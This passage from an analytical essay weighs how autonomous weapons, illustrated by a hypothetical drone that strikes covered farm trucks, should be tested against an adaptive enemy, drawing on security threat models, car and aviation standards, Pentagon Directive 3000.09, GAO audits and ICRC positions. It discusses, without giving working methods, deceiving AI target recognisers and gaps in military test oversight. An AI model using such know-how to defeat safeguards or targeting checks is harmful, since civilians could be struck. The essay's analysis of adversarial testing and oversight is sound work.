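An attack tree contains only the attacks that someone has thought of. Schneier suggests passing it to other people, over several months if necessary, but accepts that the analyst may still forget one. Organisations therefore also pay red teams to attack their systems as an enemy would. The best members are people who didn't build the system and gain nothing if it passes. For the drone, a red team might get a working copy, a yard full of old trucks, a budget and six weeks. The army will know that the weakness exists if the team discovers the tarpaulin, but a failure shows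 only that these people found nothing with that much time and money.

Security engineers respond to this imbalance by judging a defence by the best known attack on it. AES-128, a cipher that protects much of the traffic on the internet, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The best published attack, from 2011, takes about a quarter of the work of trying them all, which is still far more computation than anyone can do. Nobody has proved that a better attack is impossible, but cryptographers trust the cipher because more than twenty years of attempts to find one have failed.

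Such a judgement can become outdated. The US government adopted an earlier cipher, DES, in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. This is why Schneier thinks that the word "security" means little until someone adds "from whom?" and "for how long?"

A rating based on the best known attack depends only on how the drone responds to a covered truck, which it strikes every time. The 3,000 clean trials don't improve that rating. A supporter of reliability testing can reasonably find this too harsh, since a commander can't learn from the rating how often the drone will meet a covered truck.

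### How civil industry deals with attackers

Carmakers and aircraft makers have accepted part of the security argument. Their safety standards covered broken parts and misleading sensor readings, and when attackers became a concern, the standards bodies wrote separate documents to deal with attacks.

For cars, the standard is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Engineers trace the paths an attacker could take to reach something important, such as the brakes, and rate each path for potential harm and feasibility. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), feasibility is high if the attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a great deal. One permitted way to measure effort is by five factors: the time the attack takes, the expertise it needs, how much the attacker must know about the part, the equipment, and how long he has access to the car.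 An attack that needs a year, a team of specialists and a dismantled car would be rated very low, while one that a thief could carry out from the pavement with a laptop would be rated high, even if no thief has ever tried it.

ISO/SAE 21434 sets no target failure rate like the one in ISO 26262, the car standard for faults. *Attack feasibility*, by the software company itemis, says this is because attackers "don't roll dice". A motivated attacker takes each step as soon as he has the resources for it.

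The car standard still uses a limited threat model. The certification company UL notes in *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice* that the standard ignores the intruder and his possible motives and considers only whether an attack is technically possible. Armies have better information, because they know that the attacker exists and roughly how large his budget is, but they are less sure which failure he most wants to cause.

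DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, sets out a security process for aviation. When the European standards body EUROCAE published a companion volume, *ED-203A Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), it explained that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". The European regulator, EASA, now expects manufacturers to carry out a separate risk assessment under *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment*, examining any threat of "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" that could make an aircraft unsafe. EASA has also added cybersecurity provisions to its specifications for large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers.

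The United States has moved more slowly. Its regulators have attached special cybersecurity conditions to aircraft designs case by case. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed general design standards to replace them, but the agency had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office by June 2026, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

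Aviation's security rules cover unauthorised electronic interaction, which limits what a weapons maker can borrow from them. A truck under a tarpaulin does not interact with a drone's electronics in that way. The camera records what is there, and the software runs as its developers wrote it. ISO 21448, the car standard for sensors and algorithms that aren't good enough, leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standards, which were written mainly with intruders in mind. Altering the scene can therefore be an attack that neither covers, and it may be the cheapest one available against an autonomous weapon.

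### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Some engineers think it is a mistake to assess safety and security separately. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield write, "If it's not secure, it's not safe". Both worked at Adelard, a British consultancy that helps companies write safety cases. A safety case depends on claims about how parts of a system behave, and an attacker may be able to make any of those claims false. Netkachova and Bloomfield therefore call a safety case that leaves security out "incomplete and unconvincing".

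They single out the independence of safety barriers as something that security considerations are likely to undermine. The drone's safety case relies on that independence when it multiplies the recogniser's error rate by the operator's. From the tarpaulins that fool the recogniser, an enemy can choose the one that looks most like a troop carrier on the operator's small screen, and the operator might then catch one error in ten instead of nine.

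Attackers can also exploit safety features. Many industrial systems shut down when something seems wrong, and Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that this makes them fairly easy to disable on purpose. The drone that turns back in fog will also turn back in smoke, so a few smoke generators could keep a whole fleet away from a road. Turning back is the best way for the drone to fail as far as the farmers are concerned, but the army may find it intolerable, and commanders under pressure might be tempted to switch off the visibility sensor.

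Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to military software in *Software-Defined Defence*. They argue that existing safety certification was not designed to cover learned behaviour or to hold once an adversary is present. They also point out that halting can itself be a mission failure in defence, so designers may need systems that keep working in a degraded state. They discuss defence software in general, from command systems to drones, without singling out autonomous weapons. They want adversarial testing to begin in 2026 or 2027 and validation under realistic conditions by 2030, but acknowledge that much of the civilian technology they hope to transfer is unproven under attack. They work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers itself as a partner for this work and so has an interest in the conclusion.

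Defences against attack have drawbacks, as Lin and colleagues warn about artificial intelligence in general. Training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and repairing one weakness may open another. If engineers teach the drone to ignore covered trucks, the enemy may start covering his troop carriers.

The argument that an insecure system is unsafe reached autonomous weapons at least a decade ago. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written at the think tank Center for a New American Security, compares weapons with nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Unlike a power plant, a weapon has an enemy who wants it to go wrong. Scharre lists several ways the enemy can make that happen, including hacking the software, "spoofing" it with false data, and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting its predictable behaviour. The tarpaulins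 are behavioural hacking, since the enemy leaves the software alone and relies on it to do what it always does.

Scharre's main worry is scale. If a frightened soldier shoots at the wrong car, the soldier beside him may not make the same mistake. Drones with the same software share their mistakes, so large numbers of them can fail together. The harm then depends on how long they continue before someone steps in. If the army launches 20 drones a day and reviews the results each evening, it will hit about six covered trucks before anyone can ground the fleet. If nobody reviews the results for a month, it will hit about 180.

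Scharre's evidence comes from accidents, so he has to infer a lot about attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18% that US Army investigators considered unacceptable. Yet friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in that campaign, so the rate per flight was tiny. Human operators were able to halt the batteries after each mistake. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version might have kept firing, and that an enemy would have a strong incentive to cause such a failure. He would prefer to keep a person able to stop the weapon, which would limit the number of trucks it hits even if nobody had foreseen the tarpaulin.

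Scharre assumes that an army could lawfully use some autonomous weapons in limited situations, such as under the sea where there are no civilians, and asks only whether it could use them safely. He observes that the easier a system's behaviour is to predict, the easier it is for an adversary to exploit. This still matters to the legal debate, because lawyers want a weapon's users to be able to predict its behaviour, and whatever makes that possible may help the enemy too. An army could avoid this problem by knowing its weapon better than the enemy does, though Kerckhoffs would have advised against relying on that advantage.

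### Where to set the limit

Critics of the security view object that no weapon could ever meet its standard. An enemy who knows the design, has unlimited time and may do anything can always find some way to defeat a drone, and he can deceive human soldiers as well. A rule that failed every new weapon would leave armies with their old ones, and some of those, like the unguided rocket, might kill more farmers than the drone would.

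Security engineers reply that they never assume an unlimited enemy, because their threat model limits what the attacker can do. In Schneier's attack trees, the attacker's skill, money and willingness to take risks determine which branches matter. For example, a student probing a system for fun usually won't bribe anyone, while a terrorist may be willing to die. Netkachova and Bloomfield want engineers to specify the capability and frequency of the attacks they assume, and to justify why these represent the attacks a system could face.

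A threat model can also rule out attacks. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security researcher, claimed at a conference that he could hijack an airliner with an Android phone, and demonstrated this on a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper analysis would show that the simulation was unrealistic and help rebut the claim that the attack could work on certified aircraft.

Tarpaulins clearly belong in the drone's threat model, because any enemy can afford them. A concrete roof over every troop carrier probably does not, since carriers have to move. Factory sabotage might belong if some parts come from a country that could become the enemy.

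Each of these choices can change the verdict on the weapon, so it matters who makes them. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories check products against stated requirements and assumptions about threats. The requirements came from a US National Security Agency profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", so the certificate applied to computers whose users meant no harm. The following summer the Blaster worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

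Nobody involved in buying a weapon is an obvious choice to write its threat model. The maker knows the recogniser best but wants to sell it, and the service that ordered the drone wants it soon. Intelligence officers know the enemy, and in the United States they already assess the threats that major weapons will face, but they are likely to concentrate on what could defeat the weapon rather than what could turn it against farmers. An outside red team can find attacks that the others missed, but only within the budget and rules that one of the others sets. A lawyer who reviews the drone under Article 36 will probably have to rely on a threat model from one of these groups. If that model omits covered trucks, the drone can pass the security assessment as easily as it passed the 3,000 trials.

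## The case for testing against the countermeasures an enemy can realistically take

The US Department of Defense takes a position between the two camps. Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012 and which the department rewrote in 2023, requires testing an autonomous weapon against an opponent who adapts and who uses countermeasures he could carry out in practice. Trials without an enemy are not enough, but testers need not prepare for an enemy who can do anything. For the drone, that would mean testing against tarpaulins but not against a concrete roof over every troop carrier.

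### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covered autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It required the armed forces to check the hardware and software of both kinds rigorously and test them under realistic conditions. These measures, together with training and doctrine, "will ensure" that the weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps most of that sentence but changes the promise that the measures "will ensure" this result and describes the adversary more narrowly.

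| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training achieve | They "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | They provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| The opponent | "adaptive adversaries" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Enemy countermeasures change after approval | No specific rule | A new senior review, if the change is substantial |
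| Waiver in an emergency | Cannot cover the legal review | The waiver clause no longer makes that exception |

No tester could fulfil the promise in the old wording, because no number of clean trials rules out a failure on the next one. The department may therefore simply have become more honest. But the new wording could also lower the standard, because nobody has published how much confidence is sufficient. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense before its release that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". The 2023 section on testing also keeps some of the older promise, since it still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries.

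The one clue to what "sufficient" means is that, before development starts, senior officials must verify that the testing plans meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A drone that could kill farmers therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could only jam the wrong radio.

Suppose the drone's testers pick five countermeasures that any enemy could afford: covered trucks, painted panels, smoke, dummies and radio jamming. If the drone completes 60 trials against one of them without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails against that countermeasure at most 5% of the time. But if they make this claim for all five, the probability that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 25%. With 90 failure-free trials against each countermeasure, they can be 99% confident of each claim and at least 95% confident of all five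 together. That takes 450 trials, far fewer than the 3,000 on ordinary roads in which the testers missed the tarpaulin problem.

But 5% may be too high. If the enemy puts covered trucks into 30% of engagements, a drone that strikes one covered truck in twenty will hit about 15 of them in 1,000 launches. To hit only one, the drone would have to strike no more than about one covered truck in 300, and showing this takes roughly 900 trials with covered trucks alone and no strikes. The testers can't choose between 60 trials and 900 without a rough estimate of how often the enemy will use the trick.

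### Enemy action as a kind of failure

Both versions define failure broadly enough to include failures caused by the enemy. A weapon fails if it loses an intended function or cannot perform as designed. The listed causes include malfunctions, coding errors and human mistakes, but also cyber attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing and decoys. Under this definition, the fog and the painted panels would both count as causes of failure.

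The department then applies a safety engineer's formula, minimising the probability and consequences of failure, to everything under that heading. In 2023 it explained that the risk of unintended engagements has to fall only to "acceptable levels", and that the weapon must still be able to do its job. It does not ask for the lowest possible risk, because that would mean a weapon that never fires.

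Some parts of the formula work better than others against an enemy. Engineers can estimate how often fog will occur, but the frequency of covered trucks is harder to estimate because the enemy decides it. Limiting the consequences is easier, because a limit can hold whatever the enemy does. If the army launches five drones and checks what they hit before launching more, the first batch can destroy at most five farm trucks, even if the enemy has covered every truck in the district. The time and area limits work similarly, because a weapon that cannot finish its attack within them must break off or ask an operator.

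An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. A strike on a covered farm truck clearly qualifies, and a strike on a dummy in an empty field probably does too. Testers who counted only unintended engagements would therefore repeat the mistake of scoring a wasted drone the same as a dead farmer, so they also have to weigh the consequences of each engagement.

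The Department of Defense directive requires cybersecurity and tamper-resistant mechanisms in addition to system safety under MIL-STD-882E, the standard with the risk matrix. Weapons that use AI must also withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram these weapons on new data, so that the army can correct errors it finds in the field.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before full development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials considered. If the army had won approval for the drone with dummies in mind and then learned about the tarpaulins, it might have to seek approval again.

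Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how unclear the line between exempt weapons and those that need review can be. Drones sent after a particular formation of enemy tanks would seem to count as semi-autonomous, but if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The testing standard applies to both groups, but three senior officials review the results only for weapons that are not exempt.

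In an emergency, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from any waiver, but the 2023 text dropped that exclusion. A separate paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the general testing requirement also lies outside the waiver. An emergency waiver can remove the check by senior officials that the services have done the testing and legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. They also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

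### The order to update the directive

The 2023 directive remained unchanged through 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as in force. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

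The memorandum defines reliability as performing "without failure, under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". By these definitions, a drone that never errs on ordinary roads but always errs on covered trucks would be reliable but not robust. The memorandum requires both, and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. If the update adopts these definitions, it could make the demand for adversarial testing clearer.

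The White House also wants speed, and complains that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Some in Congress want firmer rules. The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would write planning and oversight of autonomous weapons into statute, whereas a directive is an internal order that the department can amend or waive by itself. The bill's stated policy, however, is also to maximise the use of autonomy as far as practicable.

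### What the United Kingdom asks

The British Ministry of Defence published its own rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. They put into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". A system must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry must review and test those limits regularly, particularly when it uses the system somewhere new.

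Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risk of what they are building, keep records throughout its life, and refer the riskiest projects to top officials or ministers. The ministry has also ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", so the drone would need a person somewhere in its operation before testing became relevant.

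JSP 936 is less specific about the enemy than the American directive because it applies to all military AI, from maintenance software to weapons. British testers could reasonably conclude that "robust and secure" includes covered trucks, but the American directive's phrase about countermeasures applies to them more directly. Neither government has published a maximum failure rate for a weapon facing an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

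### Nuclear weapons under two regimes

A safety rule with numbers can work alongside a security rule without them, as it does for American nuclear weapons. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits on accidental detonation. During normal storage and handling, the chance that a warhead detonates prematurely must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million. If the conventional explosive inside the warhead goes off at a single point, for example because a bullet hits it, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

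Nobody could run enough trials to show that a warhead is safe from accidental detonation, just as nobody can fly an airliner for three billion hours before certifying it, so designers rely on physical barriers. A "strong link" is a switch that isolates the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses, one that a fire or a short circuit would almost never produce. A "weak link" is a part that the circuit needs and that fails early in a fire, so the warhead is disabled before the heat can destroy the strong link.

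The Pentagon has separate rules for people who might set off a nuclear weapon on purpose. Its safety standards require "positive measures" to prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper authority, but don't specify an acceptable probability of failure. The measures include guards, personnel vetting, a ban on anyone being alone with a weapon, and permissive action links, which are coded locks that President Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Some locks disable themselves after a few wrong guesses.

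The strong link and the coded lock both require the right signal, but the strong link protects against accidents and the coded lock against intruders. The strong link's pulse pattern only has to be unlike anything an accident produces, so it would work just as well if everyone knew it, whereas the code has to be secret. Engineers could calculate the chance that an intruder guesses a six-digit code in a few attempts, but that figure would be a poor measure of the danger, because a sensible intruder would try to get the code from someone who has it.

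An unlocking code also gives no protection if the organisation sets it to something obvious to save time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the code for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros into the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

The army could set a similar pair of rules for the drone. It could require a measured failure rate in fog and ordinary traffic, and specific protections against tarpaulins and panels, such as a cap on the size of each batch, a search by a red team and an operator's veto. Officials would then not have to invent a probability for the enemy's choices.

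A nuclear weapon is kept under guard, and designers can keep it locked by default until someone with authority unlocks it. An autonomous drone has to fire without further permission, near people the enemy controls. The nuclear precedent therefore supports having two rules, but most of its security devices would not stop the enemy with the tarpaulins. They keep unauthorised people from using a weapon, and he never touches the drone, which its rightful owner fires.

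### What testers found when they attacked

Six years after Directive 3000.09 took effect, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO's auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon had carried out between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers and weapons programme managers. The tests covered many kinds of major weapons then in development, few of them autonomous.

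The Pentagon's testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons they examined, mostly using simple tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

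Operators often missed the intrusion or thought nothing of it. One team rebooted a system to simulate an attack, and its operators weren't suspicious because the system often crashed by itself. This is a practical drawback of treating enemy action as a kind of failure. A crew that sees unexplained failures every week has little reason to think an enemy caused the latest one, and may restart the machine when it should be looking for an intruder.

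Many programme managers believed that their weapons were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the tests had been too lenient, because test teams usually had days or weeks while a hostile state could spend months or years, and because programmes sometimes put parts of a system off limits. It therefore concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total. Testers at one programme found that its engineers had corrected only 1 of 20 problems identified in an earlier assessment.

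In a 2021 follow-up, GAO reported that programmes had better access to experts, did more cybersecurity testing and had more guidance. But three of the five programmes it examined closely had awarded their main contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer without such requirements in its contract can deliver a vulnerable weapon and still be paid in full, and the government may have to pay again for the repair.

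These studies show that American weapons often fell short of the 2012 promise to "ensure" performance against adaptive adversaries. They are less informative about the drone, because testers looked for ways into the computers and did not test the cameras with unusual-looking trucks. A programme could correct all 20 of its problems and still field a weapon that an enemy could defeat with a tarpaulin.

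A GAO review from October 2026 came closer to autonomous weapons. Its auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon project that used AI, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, the officials were describing their own work and had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

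### The office that checks the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that services eager for new weapons would test them honestly. The services run the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. By law, a major programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on it.

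The office has complained for years that the simulated enemies are too weak. In its report for 2018, it judged that the armed forces were getting better at defending their networks, but not fast enough to outpace their adversaries. It has also warned that the military has too few cyber red teams for the work they are given.

Test ranges can also lack realistic copies of the enemy's equipment. No American range had enough of them to test the F-35 fighter against the dense modern air defences it was meant to get past. The test office therefore insisted on 64 trial missions in a simulator, which took years longer to build than planned. By the time pilots finished these missions in September 2023, Lockheed Martin had delivered hundreds of the aircraft, and the Marines and the Air Force had flown them in combat.

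On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, mostly on contractors. The services kept their own test organisations, so testing continued. But under Directive 3000.09 the department relies on this office to oversee the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, to judge whether testers have taken "potential adversary action" into account, and to set rules for collecting data once a weapon is in service. The office now has about half the staff for that and all its other work, while the Pentagon is building far more autonomous weapons.

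The Pentagon wants the evidence to come from different sources. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it drops.

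Combat tests a weapon against an enemy who adapts and is more motivated than any red team. But the army would learn of the tarpaulin only by killing farmers, and it may not learn even then, because the wrecked truck looks like a success from the air until someone reaches it.

### Whether "realistic" means "already seen"

Critics of the middle position object to the word "realistic". The people who list countermeasures will draw on intelligence reports and past wars, so the list will contain what enemies have already done, but an adaptive adversary wins by doing something else. For example, before anyone noticed the drone's blind spot, a proposal to spend testing money on green tarpaulins would have seemed unrealistic.

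American missile defence tests lend some support to this complaint. In October 1999 an interceptor destroyed a mock warhead in space for the first time in the programme then meant to protect the United States. The only decoy was a balloon much brighter than the warhead in infrared, which the interceptor's sensors detect. The following year *Countermeasures*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists and a group at MIT, argued that any country able to build a long-range missile could do much better. It could disguise the warhead as a decoy by putting it inside a metal-coated balloon and releasing it among dozens of similar empty ones. The Pentagon defended its simple targets as a sensible start because it expected to face simple threats first.

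Even a test against a thinking enemy can go wrong if the organisers restrict him when he succeeds. In 2002 the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game against an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked with a salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats, which sank 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. They had thousands of troops waiting to practise the next phase, and his success was partly due to quirks of the simulation. But the restrictions reduced an unusually good chance to see how American plans would fare against an opponent who adapted.

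Supporters of the middle position can reply that the critics misread the phrase. A countermeasure is "practicable" if the enemy is able to carry it out, whether or not anyone has tried it. The balloons were practicable in 2000, and tarpaulins are practicable wherever they are sold. The department also requires testing against "adaptive" adversaries, a word that would be pointless if the enemy could only repeat past countermeasures. On this reading, testers should ask what the enemy could do with the money, materials and knowledge he has, much as security engineers do when they write a threat model. The word "realistic" then excludes only far-fetched countermeasures such as the concrete roofs.

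This is the better reading of the text, but programme managers have every incentive to prefer the other one. Some, for example, called GAO's test results unrealistic. The department could settle the matter by requiring a red team to draw up the list of countermeasures without restrictions. It could also require the programme to explain any omissions in writing.

A second reply starts from the fact that some countermeasures will surprise everyone, including the people who use them. Iraq lengthened its Scud missiles before the 1991 Gulf War to increase their range. Many broke up on the way down, accidentally creating decoys, and American Patriot batteries had to pick out the warhead from the debris. No test programme could cover every such case, so the department also requires monitoring, quick reprogramming and a new review when countermeasures change.

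Whether testing against realistic countermeasures is enough depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, according to congressional testimony by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Six weeks later the figure was about 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Anyone would have expected jamming, but how well the Russians used it and how quickly they improved came as a surprise.

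The department asks that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon "with sufficient rapidity" but gives no number of days. Approval may also have to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 about weapons that shoot down drones. In it, Hegseth told commanders to count delay as a risk and asked for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". An enemy's new trick may change the risk without changing the system, and ExecutiveGov's summary doesn't make clear whether that would justify a second review.

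Suppose the army notices the tarpaulins after a day but keeps flying the drones while engineers spend two weeks retraining the recogniser. At six covered trucks a day, as before, the drones would hit about 90 before the new software arrived. The total could be higher if nobody were checking what the drones hit. In GAO's 2026 survey, three of the ten officials said they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once they were in use.

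## The case for confining or banning weapons that cannot be predicted

Engineers could retrain the drone to ignore covered trucks, but the enemy would then look for something else that fools it. The ICRC, the neutral humanitarian organisation that gave rise to the Geneva Conventions, does not think good testing and review are enough. It wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and to confine the rest, even those that perform well in trials, to targets and places where a mistake is less likely to kill civilians. Its reasons, set out in an October 2025 position paper that it has since revised, are mostly legal, and none depends on an estimate of how often a weapon fails.

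### Judging a strike before anyone knows the target

A soldier who aims a guided missile at a troop carrier has chosen that vehicle, but the officer who launches the drone has not chosen a specific target. He knows the road and the target profile (the general description of shape, heat or movement that triggers a strike), but not which vehicle will match it, or when or where.

The ICRC bases its case on this gap. The law makes the people who plan or launch an attack responsible for deciding whether it is lawful. Software can measure the outline of a vehicle, but the officer must still make that decision. Nobody makes any further choice once the drone is in the air, so the officer must ensure before launch that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the drone is active.

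This reasoning assumes that the attack begins when the officer activates the drone, and the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about that. If the attack began only when the camera found a vehicle, the officer's duties at launch might be lighter, but no human would be judging the attack as it started. The ICRC also points to a 1996 treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

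How much the officer can judge in advance depends on the target. A tank or a troop carrier is a military objective "by nature" and will almost certainly still be one in an hour. A farm truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and by the time the drone arrives it may be carrying the farmer's family. The ICRC observes that a weapon that listens for a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike similar trucks full of people fleeing the fighting.

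A person's legal status can change within seconds, when they are wounded or surrender. States have not legally agreed on any single sign of surrender, and some treat a white flag as surrender while others treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it.

The officer also cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain in specific terms for a vehicle he hasn't seen. The ICRC concludes that he can meet these duties only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. He has few cases to think through if the drone flies for ten minutes over two kilometres of road that scouts have just checked, but thousands if it flies for two days over a whole district, and many of those will change during the flight.

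The ICRC thinks the law may require an army to use a weapon that a person can call off, if feasible, instead of one that acts too fast for anyone to stop.

### Firing blind

Tight limits on a drone's use don't help an officer who doesn't know how it will react to what it encounters within them. The ICRC judges the weapon itself by its normal or expected circumstances of use, though lawyers dispute what that phrase covers. If users can't direct the weapon at a specific military objective in those circumstances, it is indiscriminate by nature, and no army may use it anywhere.

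A weapon that passes can still be unlawful to use on a particular road. The ICRC's example, which closely resembles the drone, is a weapon set to attack troop carriers in an area where its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Activating it there would be an indiscriminate attack, as would activating it without knowing what else, if anything, could trigger it. On this reading, an officer who has heard about the tarpaulins and launches over a farm road anyway would clearly break the law, and an officer whose army never looked for blind spots might break it too.

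The ICRC's view of the enemy is close to that of the security engineers. It lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in war because these dangers are not present to the same degree in peacetime settings. The paper contains no measurements, though the Excalibur shell's rapid decline in Ukraine shows how large the difference can be for a guided weapon. The ICRC also expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to adversarial attacks and countermeasures, which they could not learn from an average failure rate in trials without an enemy.

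The ICRC is even more sceptical about swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another and may behave collectively in ways that no single weapon does. If each of 20 drones can either attack or hold off, the swarm has 2²⁰, just over a million, possible responses to a single scene. Nobody can test them all in every scene, so developers have to work from "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate a swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that such weapons are likely to be indiscriminate by nature when they rely on machine learning.

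If it applied to all autonomous weapons, this doubt would undermine the case for certifying them like cars and aircraft, because a safety case consists largely of probabilities over anticipated inputs. The ICRC doesn't go that far, and the use of probabilities can't be the whole objection. Gunners know only that about half their shells will land within a certain distance of the aiming point, and lawyers don't condemn artillery for that alone. But a gunner knows from this figure that the harm will probably fall around a point he chose, whereas the officer using the drone can't work out from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 which truck the drone will hit, or where.

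The word "anticipated" is a greater weakness, because a distribution over anticipated inputs leaves out those nobody anticipated, and an enemy has every reason to look for them.

### "Any and all" or "reasonably foreseeable"

The ICRC doesn't settle how much the officer must foresee. Read literally, a duty to ensure that any and all possible strikes are lawful is a worst-case standard, stricter than that of most security engineers, whose threat models assume limits on what the enemy can do. Even in clear air the drone strikes civilians in 1 use out of 1,000, so an unlawful strike is always possible. Under this standard no officer could ever launch it over a road with a farm truck on it, and few other weapons would be acceptable either.

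In the same passage, however, the ICRC requires users to account for all "reasonably foreseeable" changes in circumstances between launch and strike. That standard covers what a sensible commander would expect and leaves out real surprises.

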